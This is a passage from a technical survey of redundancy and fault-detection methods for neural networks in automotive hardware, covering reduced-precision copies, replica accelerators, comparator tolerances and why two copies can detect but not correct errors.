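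The compiler adds the copy to the program. The added instructions round the inputs to 32 bits, repeat the calculation in the 32-bit units, round the 64-bit result to 32 bits and compare the two. They can compare the results by dividing one by the other, but subtracting their bit patterns as whole numbers is faster. Neighbouring floating-point numbers have consecutive bit patterns, so the difference is the number of representable steps between the two results.

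To set the tolerance, the researchers ran each program without faults on many inputs and recorded the smallest and largest differences. In one trial of 10 million additions and 10 million multiplications, false alarms disappeared at a relative tolerance of about 10⁻⁷, and the comparison still detected about 75% of injected errors. Narrowing the tolerance quickly produced false alarms, while widening it reduced detection only slowly, so it is safer to set it slightly too wide than slightly too narrow.

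The tolerance also depends on how many operations the program performs between checks. It was 2 steps for a single multiplication and 970 steps, or roughly 0.01% of the value, for 1,000 in a row. Rounding the 64-bit result to 32 bits discards its lowest 29 bits, and a tolerance of 970 steps covers about 10 more. Flips in about 39 of the 64 bits can then go undetected, although these bits affect the value least.

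A tolerance measured this way depends on the test inputs, so an unusual input can make the copies differ by more than the tolerance even when there is no fault. The researchers therefore recommend responding to an alarm by going back to the last check and running both copies in 64 bits. They also place a check before every branch that depends on the data, because a tiny rounding difference could otherwise make the copies take different branches.

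### Coverage and cost

The researchers injected more than 420,000 single-bit flips into three small test programs and four realistic ones. The small programs repeated additions, multiplications, or combined multiply-and-add operations. The realistic ones multiplied matrices, simulated particles, priced financial options, and computed a Walsh transform, which is used in signal processing.

The table gives the time and energy that the reduced-precision comparison added to each program, the share of output errors it detected, and the overhead of duplicating the program in full 64-bit precision. Full duplication detected more than 95% of errors in every case.

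| Program | Extra time | Extra energy | Errors detected | Full copy: time | Full copy: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, check every operation | 34.9% | 104% | 67.1% | | |
| Addition, check every 1,000 | 0.1% | 24% | 59.8% | 94.2% | 111% |
| Multiplication, check every operation | 35.3% | 106% | 74.5% | | |
| Multiplication, check every 1,000 | 0.1% | 32% | 70.0% | 94.4% | 124% |
| Multiply-and-add, check every operation | 35.3% | 111% | 55.4% | | |
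| Multiply-and-add, check every 1,000 | 0.1% | 33% | 57.2% | 99.1% | 124% |
| Matrix multiplication | 13.0% | 62% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 108% |
| Particle simulation | 18.1% | 56% | 83.4% | 83.6% | 107% |
| Option pricing | 5.8% | 13.8% | 66.2% | 50.5% | 76.7% |
| Walsh transform | 37.4% | 50.1% | 75.6% | 94.6% | 106.6% |

The 32-bit copy increases energy use more than running time because the 32-bit units run in parallel with the 64-bit ones but still draw power. Checking less often greatly reduces both increases, with no consistent loss of detection. A small error may grow over the next few hundred operations until it exceeds the tolerance. Frequent checks also add instructions that a fault can corrupt.

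The researchers then exposed a GPU running the three small programs to neutron beams at Los Alamos in the United States and Didcot in Britain. Each configuration ran for more than 100 hours, equivalent to about 11,000 years of natural exposure. The comparison detected 74% of output errors on average and 86% in the best case. These rates were higher than those for the injected flips, probably because a neutron often corrupts several bits or several parallel calculations, and a single corrupted bit outside the tolerance is enough to raise the alarm.

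The abstract reports coverage of up to 86% for as little as 0.1% more time and 24% more energy, but no single test gave all three figures. The smallest increases in time and energy come from the addition program with a check every 1,000 operations, which detected only 59.8% of injected errors. The 86% comes from a beam test. For neural networks, the most relevant result is for matrix multiplication, which accounts for more than 70% of the operations in a convolutional network. There the method detected 63.4% of errors and took 13% more time and 62% more energy.

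### Are the missed errors harmless?

By conventional standards, this coverage is too low for a car's most critical functions. *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor* (2018), an earlier paper by the lead researcher, Fernandes dos Santos, puts the ASIL-D requirement at 99% detection. But Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues argue that most of the errors the comparison misses are too small to matter.

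Every program ran to completion after an alarm, so that the effect of both detected and missed errors on the output could be measured. In the small programs, nearly all missed errors changed the output by less than 0.1%, except in a run of 100 multiplications, where they changed it by up to 5%. In matrix multiplication and the particle simulation, about 90% of missed errors changed the output by less than 1%.

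They next tested whether a 1% error matters in YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects in camera images. In each of 1,000 trials, they added a 1% error to a whole matrix, or to one row of it, in a randomly chosen layer. None of these errors changed the detected objects. Errors between 1% and 100% changed them in about 12% of trials. If missed errors under 1% count as harmless, the share of errors that are either detected or harmless rises to between 95% and 98%.

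In matrix multiplication, the comparison missed 36.6% of errors. About a tenth of the missed errors, or 3.7% of all errors, exceeded 1%. If 12% of these larger errors changed a detection, fewer than one error in 200 would both escape the comparison and affect the network's output.

This estimate relies on errors the researchers inserted into the network. They did not run YOLOv3 alongside a reduced-precision copy and check which faults the comparison missed. If the 1% error scaled every number in a matrix by the same factor, it would also have been milder than it sounds, because equal scaling keeps the numbers in the same order. But an uneven error can reverse a close decision. Suppose a healthy network scores a sign 5.62 for Stop and 5.60 for Yield. Raising only the Yield score by 0.5% brings it to 5.628 and changes the output to Yield.

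Object detectors have a similar weak point at their confidence threshold. Caro, Tabani and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection* that YOLOv3 by default reports only objects with confidence above 50%. An error that shifts confidence by up to 5 percentage points can therefore add or remove only objects whose confidence was between 45% and 55%. The researchers ran YOLOv3 on driving videos with lower-precision numbers, simplified arithmetic circuits and random faults all at once, and accuracy stayed within 1% of the baseline.

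Part of that tolerance comes from averaging each object's confidence over three video frames. If a transient fault disturbs one calculation and reduces a reading from 60% to 40%, the average is still 53%, and the system keeps the object. A persistent fault, such as a corrupted weight, could reduce all three readings to 40%, and the system would drop the object. The argument that small errors are harmless is therefore much stronger for transient faults than for persistent ones.

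The results may also not apply to the formats that neural networks use. Most networks run in 32 bits or fewer, so a lower-precision copy would use 16 or 8. Steps in the 16-bit format are 8,192 times coarser than in the 32-bit format. For 1,000 multiply-and-add operations, dos Santos and colleagues measured a tolerance of 484 steps, which is less than 0.01% of a 32-bit value. If a 16-bit copy differed by as many steps, the tolerance would be almost half the value. Many accelerators reduce the difference by multiplying in 16 bits but adding the products in 32. Even so, the tolerance would have to be measured again, along with the size of the errors that it would leave undetected.

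### A low-precision replica accelerator

A chip designer can also build a smaller circuit for the copy instead of using idle units. *Efficient Diverse Redundant DNNs for Autonomous Driving* (Caro, Fornt and Abella, 2023) proposes pairing the main accelerator with a smaller replica that drops some bits of each number. The design is modelled on lockstep cores, except that the two accelerators differ in precision. This difference provides the kind of diversity that ISO 26262 requires at its highest level, without a second full accelerator.

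Dropping bits saves circuitry because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits it handles. A 32-bit floating-point multiplier works on 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1 that the format does not store. If the replica discards the lowest 16 bits of each number, 8 significant bits remain, and the core of its multiplier needs about a ninth of the area. This truncation changes 0.51 to 0.5078.

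The replica receives the same stream of data from memory as the main accelerator and keeps pace with it. This avoids a second set of memory reads, which can take as much time and energy as the arithmetic. But if a weight is already wrong when it leaves memory, both accelerators receive the wrong value. Dropping the low bits removes the error only if the flip was in one of those bits, where it would have done little harm. The design therefore depends on error-correcting codes to protect the memory.

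Each accelerator runs an object detector and produces a list of objects. Positions and confidences differ slightly between the two lists, so the system has to match them. Caro, Fornt and Abella do this with a simple heuristic. They report that when faults occur, the system misses or wrongly adds only a few relatively small objects.

Small objects in an image are often distant, and Caro, Tabani and colleagues argue that errors about them matter less than errors about large objects in the foreground. This is reasonable in slow traffic, but at 130 km/h a car reaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead in about four seconds. A nearby traffic cone can also look small. Whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on the object's distance and type as well as its size in the image.

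*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) suggests placing such an approximate accelerator in a safety island, a separate part of the chip with stronger protection. The approximate accelerator would check a large, precise one elsewhere on the chip. The check would be whether both had detected the same object, because neural networks rarely need results that match bit for bit.

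Two channels that use the same number format may still need a tolerance, because their outputs can differ without a fault. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compared 8-bit networks on processors, GPUs and automotive accelerators and found that their results were not portable from one device to another. The study warns that this threatens the agreement that redundant computing relies on.

### Repeating only selected neurons

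A designer can instead keep full precision and repeat only part of the network. *D2NN* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier method from the group behind *DeepDyve*, duplicates individual neurons, the units that each compute one weighted sum. According to *FT-DeepNets* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2022), it scores each neuron by adding up the absolute values of its weights, and duplicates the neurons with the highest scores. A neuron with weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.1, for example, scores 1.4. The originals belong to a primary network and the duplicates to a secondary one. The two networks share all the other neurons, and each produces its own output.

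A fault in a duplicated neuron causes an error in only one network, so the two outputs may differ. An error in a shared neuron changes both outputs in the same way. The choice of which neurons to duplicate therefore determines what the comparison can detect. Baek and colleagues criticise choosing them by weight size alone, since this does not always identify the neurons that matter most to the output.

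Baek and colleagues' own method duplicates kernels, the small sets of weights that a convolutional layer applies across the image. They tried choosing which kernels to duplicate by weight size, by the estimated effect of a change in each kernel on the network's error, and by how much information each kernel's output carried. All three rankings protected accuracy better than choosing at random.

The network uses averaging and never compares the duplicates. The version that needs less computation averages the original and duplicate weights before using them. If a fault changes a weight from 0.6 to zero, the average with the intact copy is 0.3, so the error is halved. The version that needs more computation produces a separate output map with each kernel and averages the maps, which also reduces errors that arise during the calculation.

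Averaging works only if the error is limited in size. Baek and colleagues tested faults that set values to zero, so no error could exceed the original value. The exponent flip turned a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, and averaging that with an intact copy would still give about 8.5 × 10³⁷. Comparing the two weights would have detected the fault immediately.

The main test used a network that finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in thermal images. Its accuracy, measured as mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without faults. Setting 1% of the weights and 1% of the values in the output maps to zero reduced it to 0.26. With half the kernels duplicated, averaging the weights raised accuracy to 0.36 and lowered the speed from 119 frames per second to 100. Averaging the maps instead raised accuracy to 0.37 and lowered the speed to 69 frames per second.

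Zeroing 1% of the weights corrupts tens of thousands of values, far more than one particle strike would, so the experiment is closer to running a chip at too low a voltage than to an occasional bit flip. Duplicating half the kernels recovered less than half the accuracy lost to these faults.

*D2NN* reached 0.33 in the same test, but the comparison was not entirely fair, as Baek and colleagues partly acknowledge. They built a simplified version of *D2NN* from two complete networks and averaged the outputs. This measured how well *D2NN* preserves accuracy, but not how many faults comparing its two outputs would detect.

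### Repeating the largest products

Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated Integrity Replica*, also compare results, but they repeat individual multiplications. Their system runs on a chip that combines an ordinary processor with programmable logic, circuits that a designer can configure after manufacture. While the neural network runs in the programmable logic, the processor is often idle, so the system uses that time to recalculate selected results in software. If a recalculated result differs from the circuit's result by more than a set tolerance, the processor simulates the circuit from its last saved state and writes the corrected state back.

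To choose what to recalculate, the researchers flipped bits in the products of multiplications in LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Most errors in the convolutional layers disappeared before the output, while errors in the final, fully connected layers were more likely to change the class. The researchers ranked the products in those final layers by size. Every fault that changed the class was among the largest 30% of products in the first of the three layers, and among the largest 17% and 18% in the other two. These products made up about 5% of all the multiplications in the network.

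The processor is too slow to check every product while the accelerator runs. The accelerator computes a layer of 4,096 products in 44 microseconds, and in that time the processor can recalculate only 311 of them, or 7.6%. Checking the largest 30% takes about 170 microseconds, almost four times as long as computing the layer, so a system that must not act on unchecked results would have to wait even for this partial check. Checking all of them would make the accelerator wait about 530 microseconds.

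Malik and colleagues report detecting at least 95% of faults without adding any circuitry to the programmable logic. They injected the faults by altering saved copies of the circuit's state, which tests whether the comparison detects a wrong value but not whether the system saves the state in time to record a real disturbance. Full duplication roughly doubled both the circuitry and the power in their tests, although their power figures cover only the programmable logic and exclude the processor's extra work.

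The 30% threshold comes from one small network, and the researchers warn against using it for others. The arithmetic does not guarantee that faults in small products are harmless. With integers, changing bit 6 from 0 to 1 adds 64 to a product, whether it was 3 or 3,000. Larger networks would need a new fault-injection study, and the same network might need one if its inputs changed.

### Which faults each copy can miss

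The methods differ most in how they handle a corrupted weight:

| Method | What it repeats | Corrupted stored weight | Other faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-precision duplication | Every protected calculation, with fewer bits | Missed if both copies read it | Errors within the rounding tolerance |
| Low-precision replica accelerator | The whole network, with fewer bits | Missed if wrong before it reaches both accelerators | Errors that affect a few small objects |
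| *D2NN* | Selected neurons | Detectable in duplicated neurons | Faults in shared neurons |
| *FT-DeepNets* | Selected kernels | Halved in duplicated kernels, with no alarm | All others, because it compares nothing |
| *Emulated Integrity Replica* | The largest products in the final layers | Detectable in the repeated products | Faults in earlier layers and smaller products |

In the earlier Stop sign example, a reduced-precision copy that reads the same memory also uses the corrupted weight, so both channels output Yield and the comparator accepts the answer. A separately trained checker with weights stored elsewhere could still output Stop.

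The system could store a second set of weights in 16 bits, which would increase the weight memory of a 32-bit network by half. Alternatively, it could protect the shared weights with error-correcting codes and use the reduced-precision copy only to detect errors in the arithmetic. dos Santos and colleagues assume this memory protection in their design, although the GPU they placed in the neutron beam lacked it.

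## Comparing outputs that differ even when nothing is wrong

A comparator can check two lockstep cores bit by bit because their outputs always match when neither core is faulty. Two fault-free networks with different weights, or with the same weights rounded to different precisions, rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so the comparator needs a rule for which differences to ignore. The rule depends on whether the networks output a class, a set of scores or a list of objects.

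### Class labels and scores

Labels are the easiest outputs to compare because checking whether two classes match, as DeepDyve does, needs no tolerance. However, a label does not show how close the decision was.

To compare scores, the comparator first converts them into probabilities, using the distillation formula with *T* = 1. This step is needed because two networks' scores can differ even when their probabilities are identical. For example, adding 10 to every score changes neither the class nor the probabilities. The comparator then raises an alarm if the two networks' probabilities for any class differ by more than the tolerance.

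The table applies both methods to signs that can only be Stop or Yield, with a tolerance of 0.10:

| Situation | Main network's probability of Stop | Checker's probability of Stop | Difference | Comparing labels | Comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Stop sign, no fault | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Faded Stop sign, no fault | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 | False alarm | Accepts |
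| Clear Stop sign, fault leaves the class unchanged | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.13 | Accepts | Alarm |
| Faded Stop sign, fault changes the class to Yield | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.07 | Alarm | Accepts |

Comparing scores avoids the false alarm on the faded sign, but it misses the only fault that made the main network's output wrong. A tolerance of 0.05 would catch that fault but would also raise a false alarm on the clear sign when nothing is wrong. Combining the methods does not remove this conflict. Raising the alarm when either test fails detects both faults but keeps the false alarm, while requiring both tests to fail removes the false alarm but detects neither fault.

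### Lists of objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, a position in the image and a confidence. The two lists can differ in length and order, so the comparator has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU(*A*, *B*) = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*)

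Suppose the main network draws a box 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall around a pedestrian. The checker draws a box of the same size, 20 pixels further right and 10 pixels lower. The boxes share 80 × 190 = 15,200 pixels. Each covers 20,000, so together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,200 = 24,800, and the IoU is 15,200 / 24,800, or 0.61. A comparator that requires an IoU of at least 0.5 treats the boxes as the same pedestrian, but one that requires at least 0.7 finds two unmatched boxes and raises a false alarm.

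Small boxes are harder to match. If a distant pedestrian's box is 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, a shift of 4 pixels sideways and 2 down reduces the IoU to 0.37.

A simple comparator discards every box below a confidence cut-off, then calculates the IoU of every pair of same-class boxes, one from each list. It matches the pair with the highest IoU, removes both boxes, and repeats until no remaining pair reaches the required overlap. It then counts each leftover box as a disagreement.

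The cut-off also causes false alarms. If the main network gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.52 and the checker gives 0.48, a cut-off of 0.50 keeps the pedestrian in the main network's list but removes it from the checker's. The comparator could avoid this by also searching the other network's weaker boxes, down to a confidence of 0.30, before it reports a box as unmatched, but it could then miss a real fault. If a fault lowers the main network's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.80 to 0.45, the main network no longer reports the pedestrian, yet the comparator matches the weak box with the checker's box and raises no alarm.

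*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for merging the object lists from several detectors. The affirmative rule keeps an object that any detector found, the consensus rule requires at least half of the detectors, and the unanimous rule requires all of them. With two detectors, one is half, so the consensus rule gives the same list as the affirmative rule. In the paper's example, both detectors find a person, one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, so a duplex comparator would flag only the bicycle.

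Some comparisons ignore disagreements in one direction. *SETA* (2026) tests a vision system for railway vehicles by running it on an image and a degraded version of it. The detections in the degraded image must be a subset of those in the original, so degradation may remove detections but not add them. A similar rule could suit a small checker that often overlooks distant objects. The comparator would raise an alarm only if the checker detected an object that the main network had not. It would therefore accept any non-existent object that a fault added to the main network's output.

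### Setting the tolerance

Designers usually set the tolerance from fault-free runs, as with reduced-precision copies. Suppose they use 1,000 images and set it at the largest difference they find. If the next image comes from the same source and is independent of the others, each of the 1,001 images is equally likely to have the largest difference, so the probability that the next image causes a false alarm is 1 in 1,001. For a camera taking 40 frames a second, that is one false alarm about every 25 seconds on average.

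Consecutive frames resemble each other, so in practice false alarms would come in clusters. Still, to limit them to one frame an hour, the comparator must accept all but one in 144,000 healthy frames, and measuring a difference that rare takes at least that many independent images. With less data, the designer has to add a margin or average several readings, and either change can hide faults.

The calculation also assumes that the images in service resemble those used to set the tolerance. A pair of networks might differ by at most 0.08 in daylight but by 0.15 at night, when both are less certain. A tolerance of 0.10 set in daylight would then cause false alarms every night, while a tolerance of 0.20, wide enough for both conditions, would hide more faults by day. *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-Based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (2024) treats the ability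 of driving models to generalise beyond their training data as a primary concern. The checker adds to this problem because it was trained to imitate the main network only on the training images. Retraining either network also changes the differences, so the designer has to measure the tolerance again. A rising alarm rate can be a sign that the tolerance is out of date, but a persistent fault can also cause it.

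Biasielli, Bolchini and colleagues, in *A Smart Fault Detection Scheme for Reliable Image Processing Applications*, measured the trade-off in a program that marks buildings in satellite photographs. The program has four processing steps, called filters, and runs two identical copies of each. The researchers simulated errors in the filters' outputs and used a separate program, which had the correct result, to judge whether the final output was still usable. They then tried comparators that reject an output if more than a certain share of its pixels differ between the copies. The table gives averages over the four filters, as shares of all the test images, every one of which contained an error:

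| Comparator | Usable outputs rejected | Unusable outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects if over 1% of pixels differ | 11.57% | 0.00% |
| Rejects if over 5% of pixels differ | 6.32% | 0.26% |
| Rejects if over 10% of pixels differ | 3.28% | 2.16% |
| Trained network | 3.33% | 1.01% |

### A trained network as the comparator

The last row of the table is for the "smart checker" that the Politecnico di Milano group proposes instead of a pixel count. The number of differing pixels does not show whether the differences matter. A fault that slightly brightens a whole image may leave every building recognisable, while one that moves a narrow strip sideways may displace several.

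The smart checker subtracts one copy's output from the other's. If every pixel of the difference is zero, the checker accepts the output immediately. Otherwise, it shrinks the difference and the original photograph to a tenth of their height and width and passes both to a small convolutional network, which outputs "pass" or "fail". If the result is "fail", the system runs the filter again.

To train this network, Biasielli and colleagues injected faults into the running program and sorted the resulting errors into types, such as shifted areas, black spots and changes in brightness. They then applied these errors to 1,000 photographs, ten times each, which produced far more examples than fault injection alone would have. They trained a separate network to judge each of the four filters.

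The trained network rejected about as many usable outputs as the 10% pixel rule and accepted half as many unusable ones, but the stricter pixel rules were safer. With a check after every filter, the whole program still accepted an unusable result in 0.58% of trials with the trained network, but in none with the 1% or 5% rule.

The smart checker saved an average of 6.35% of the running time compared with exact comparison, because it avoids unnecessary reruns. But this saving applies only to runs with a fault. If one run in a million has a fault, the average saving across all runs is about 6 parts in 100 million, which hardly justifies accepting more unusable outputs. The method makes more sense where faults are frequent or where there is no time for a rerun.

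It would also need changes to work with a main network and a smaller checker. Their outputs almost always differ slightly, so the shortcut for a difference of zero would rarely apply, and the judging network would have to run on nearly every input. Its training data would need many examples of outputs that differ when nothing is wrong.

### Altering the input and comparing the meaning

Other designs run the same network twice on slightly different inputs. The two runs then perform different arithmetic, so a fault is less likely to affect both in the same way. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, a 2024 paper, argues that systems should compare the outputs of camera-based detectors by their meaning, such as whether both runs report a pedestrian with enough confidence.

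The accompanying software, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), runs the object detector YOLOv4 two or three times on each image. It can mirror the image, shift it by a few pixels, rotate it slightly, blur it or add noise. If an alteration moves the objects, the software reverses the movement in the output before combining the lists of detected objects. For example, mirroring an image 1,000 pixels wide moves a car from between 200 and 300 pixels from the left edge to between 700 and 800, so the software converts the car's box back to its original position.

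The software also treats cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks as a single vehicle class. It combines the lists by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. If one run gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.8 and the other gives 0.3, averaging gives 0.55, above the default cut-off of 0.5. Combining the lists produces a single answer without raising an alarm, so a system that needs to know about the fault must also compare them first.

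Altering the input must not change the correct answer. Mirroring an image of a pedestrian is harmless, but mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign. Small alterations are less likely to cause this problem, but they leave the two calculations more alike. Both runs also use the same weights, so a corrupted weight can affect both, and both can make the same misprediction.

The Barcelona researchers also hope to reduce mispredictions, because a network that misses an object in one version of an image may detect it in another. These differences can cause false alarms in a fault detector, for example when a network running on fault-free hardware detects a cyclist only in the mirrored image.

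### Alternating frames between two driving agents

DiverseAV, a 2022 design, obtains two different inputs without altering any images. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues run two copies of the same driving software, called agents, on one set of processors. One agent receives the even-numbered camera frames and the other the odd-numbered ones. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene but contain different bits. For instance, if a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in each of its three colours, 18 of its 24 bits change.

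The comparator compares the agents' throttle, brake and steering commands. A transient fault normally affects only one agent. A permanent defect in the processor affects both, but usually corrupts their commands differently because their inputs differ. Each agent processes half the frames, so total computation barely rises, although memory use doubles.

To set the tolerances, the researchers ran the agents without faults on three simulated routes, each 10 to 15 minutes long. They divided the car's speed and acceleration into small intervals and recorded the largest difference in throttle and brake commands for each combination. They did the same for steering, using the car's turning rate and how fast that rate was changing. This allows the tolerance to be wider where healthy agents tend to differ more, but the tolerance for a combination that rarely occurs on the test routes is based on very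 little data.

Healthy agents differ most when the car changes from slowing down to speeding up, because the reason for the change appears in one agent's input a frame earlier than in the other's. To avoid alarms from such brief differences, the comparator averages recent readings. With a window of three readings, throttle differences of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.04 average 0.12, which is within a tolerance of 0.15.

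The researchers injected 3,039 faults into the GPU in three simulated emergencies, such as a car ahead braking suddenly. Only 37 caused a crash or moved the car more than 2 metres from its normal path. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that came in one of these hazardous runs, and recall is the share of hazardous runs that raised an alarm:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
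| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Two agents with the same frames and separate processors | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| One agent, compared with its own previous command | 0.17 | 0.52 |

These are the best results for DiverseAV among the settings the researchers tried. They also estimate, from four missed cases, that the probability of a fault escaping detection and causing a hazard is about 0.001. This figure is low mainly because nearly 99% of the injected faults were harmless. The comparison missed about one in eight of the hazardous faults.

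The fully duplicated system had low precision because it often detected faults that did not endanger the car. Its agents received identical frames, so their commands probably differed less when there was no fault, and the learned tolerances were tighter. The difference in precision is a rough guide, because the duplicated system had only 1,500 test runs and precision depends on how many of the injected faults are hazardous. An alarm about a harmless fault is also useful if that fault is permanent and might cause a crash later.

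DiverseAV raised no alarm in 150 fault-free runs of the three emergencies. Each run lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so together they cover 75 to 150 minutes of driving. A system that averaged one false alarm an hour would have an 8% to 29% chance of raising none in that time, so the test cannot show that false alarms are rare enough for everyday use.

### Lining up the outputs in time

The comparator also needs outputs that describe the same moment. Doran, Ganz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dependable neural networks through redundancy, a comparison of redundant architectures* that even two similar networks may not finish at exactly the same time, so the platforms that run them need synchronisation. For identical processors, *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024) lists methods such as synchronised clocks and time-triggered protocols, which start each operation at a scheduled time. A main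 network and a smaller checker execute different instructions, so they cannot run in lockstep. The comparator can instead label each output with its camera frame number and match the labels.

If the checker takes 3 milliseconds and the main network takes 30, the comparator stores the checker's output for 27 milliseconds until the main network's output for the same frame arrives. Comparing it with the main network's previous output could cause a false alarm because objects may have moved. Jha and colleagues measured how far objects moved between consecutive frames in real driving videos at 10 frames a second. The median was 5 pixels, but a tenth of the objects moved at least 22 pixels. For a box 40 pixels wide, moving 5 pixels sideways gives an IoU of 0.78, and moving 22 pixels gives 0.29, well below the usual requirement of 0.5.

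A network that has crashed may never produce an output, so the comparator needs a time limit. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) uses one in a network that spans several modules, where each layer must wait for the whole previous layer. A module that misses the limit counts as failed. If the limit is too short, a healthy but slow network causes false alarms. A longer limit delays the response, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost 3 metres during each tenth of a second of delay.

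Some driving systems have no common frame by which to match two agents' outputs. In Baidu's Apollo, the cameras deliver 20 images a second, the radars 50 readings and the laser scanner 10, while the software issues 100 commands a second from a continuously updated model of the surroundings. Two such agents would produce twice as many commands in no fixed order. Jha and colleagues suggest driving with one agent's commands and using the other's only for checking, or averaging the two. Averaging halves an error in one agent's command, but the remaining half still reaches the wheels.

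### Faults in the comparator

A faulty comparator may flag every pair of outputs, so that the system constantly stops or reruns, which is inconvenient but obvious. It may instead accept every pair, in which case the system appears to work normally but no longer detects disagreements. If the comparator also passes the main network's output to the rest of the system, a fault can corrupt that output after the comparison, and the second channel cannot catch the error even if it is working correctly.

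A single flipped bit can disable the comparison. If the comparator stores a tolerance of 0.10 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 3.4 × 10³⁷, and no difference between two probabilities can exceed that. In DiverseAV, which keeps a table of tolerances, the same flip would disable one check for one combination of speed and acceleration. A corrupted weight in the smart checker's network could also go unnoticed until a filter fails, because that network runs only when the two copies differ. Biasielli and colleagues injected errors only into the filters, so their results do not cover this case.

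A comparator that accepts everything does no harm until a channel also fails. If comparators fail in this way at a rate of 100 FIT, the probability of such a failure in 10,000 hours of driving is 0.1%, which is small compared with the share of faults that a healthy comparator misses. A comparator fault that corrupts the forwarded output is more serious because it can cause harm without a second fault, so its rate counts directly towards the system's 10 FIT limit.

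Conventional duplicated circuits often use a two-rail checker, which reports its result on two wires. The wires carry opposite values when the inputs match and equal values when they differ. In normal operation, the pair alternates between 01 and 10. If one wire sticks at 1, the pair soon reads 11, which the system treats as an alarm.

A two-rail checker tests for exact equality, so it cannot compare two lists of boxes directly. But matching boxes requires far less computation than running a neural network, so the system can run the comparison program on two lockstep cores. Both cores receive the same lists and must produce identical results, which a two-rail checker can then compare bit by bit. At start-up and at regular intervals, the system can also give the comparison program a pair of outputs that should cause an alarm, to reveal a corrupted tolerance or a program that accepts everything.

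## Why a disagreement does not show which network is wrong

After a disagreement, a system needs to know whether a hardware fault has occurred, which channel the fault is in, and which output is true of the world. Suppose the main network outputs Yield, the checker outputs Stop, and the comparator works correctly. Any of these situations could be the cause:

| Actual sign | Hardware fault | What happened | Correct output |
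|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Main network's channel | A flipped bit changed Stop to Yield | Checker's |
| Stop, covered in snow | None | The main network mispredicted | Checker's |
| Yield, faded | None | The checker mispredicted | Main network's |
| Yield | Checker's channel | A flipped bit changed Yield to Stop | Main network's |
| Yield, faded | Main network's channel | Both networks would have output Stop, but a flipped bit changed the main network's output to Yield | Main network's |
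| Speed limit | None | Both networks mispredicted | Neither |

The comparator receives the same two labels in every situation, so without further evidence it cannot tell which channel is wrong. In the fifth situation, the faulty channel has the correct output, so locating a fault does not always show which output to use.

### What identical copies can show

If both channels run the same network on the same input, a mismatch shows that a hardware fault has occurred, provided that healthy copies always give the same result. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, checked this by presenting one image to a trained network 10,000 times, and the scores were identical every time. They then skipped the experiment with two identical networks because they expected it to reveal only random hardware errors. *Safe-NEureka* relies on the same property in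 its redundant mode, where both halves of the accelerator receive identical inputs and a circuit compares their outputs bit by bit.

The copies must also do their arithmetic in the same order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding discards the 1, but subtracting first gives 1. Changing the batch size, the number of inputs a chip processes together, can change the order of its additions. *Sirius-Tiamat*, a 2026 study of compressed networks, therefore reruns its uncompressed network with different batch sizes to measure how many answers change without compression.

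A mismatch between identical copies does not show which copy is faulty. In *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, Butler (2008) describes self-checking pairs of processors, which work much like lockstep cores. If the outputs differ, the comparator blocks the output and shuts down the pair, so a healthy processor stops along with the faulty one. Butler notes that this wastes more working hardware than voting among several processors does.

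Identical copies also make the same mispredictions, so even if the system could identify the faulty copy and discard its output, the remaining output would be only as reliable as the main network normally is.

When a smaller network checks the main one, a disagreement does not even show that a fault has occurred. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler network can never agree with the original on every input.

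### Why two copies cannot correct an error

According to an old adage, sailors should take one chronometer or three to sea, but never two. A navigator works out longitude from the time, and at the equator an error of four seconds moves the calculated position by one nautical mile. If two chronometers differ by 40 seconds, they give positions 10 nautical miles apart, and the navigator has no way to tell which is right. A second chronometer is still useful, because a navigator with only one would not know that anything was wrong.

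The mathematics of error-correcting codes provides a precise version of the same point. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) discusses computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, a US Army test site. The computers ran unattended at night and at weekends, and in an early period their relays failed two or three times a day. Self-checking circuits detected the failures before they could produce wrong results, but the calculation often stopped. Hamming wanted a machine that could correct the error and continue.

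Richard Hamming defined the distance between two strings of bits as the number of positions in which they differ. If a system stores one bit twice, the valid strings are 00 and 11, which are a distance of 2 apart. Flipping one bit of either string produces 01 or 10. Neither is valid, so the system can detect the error. But it cannot determine which string was stored, because 01 and 10 are each one flip away from both 00 and 11. A code whose valid strings are at least 2 apart can detect one error, but correcting one requires a distance of at least 3.

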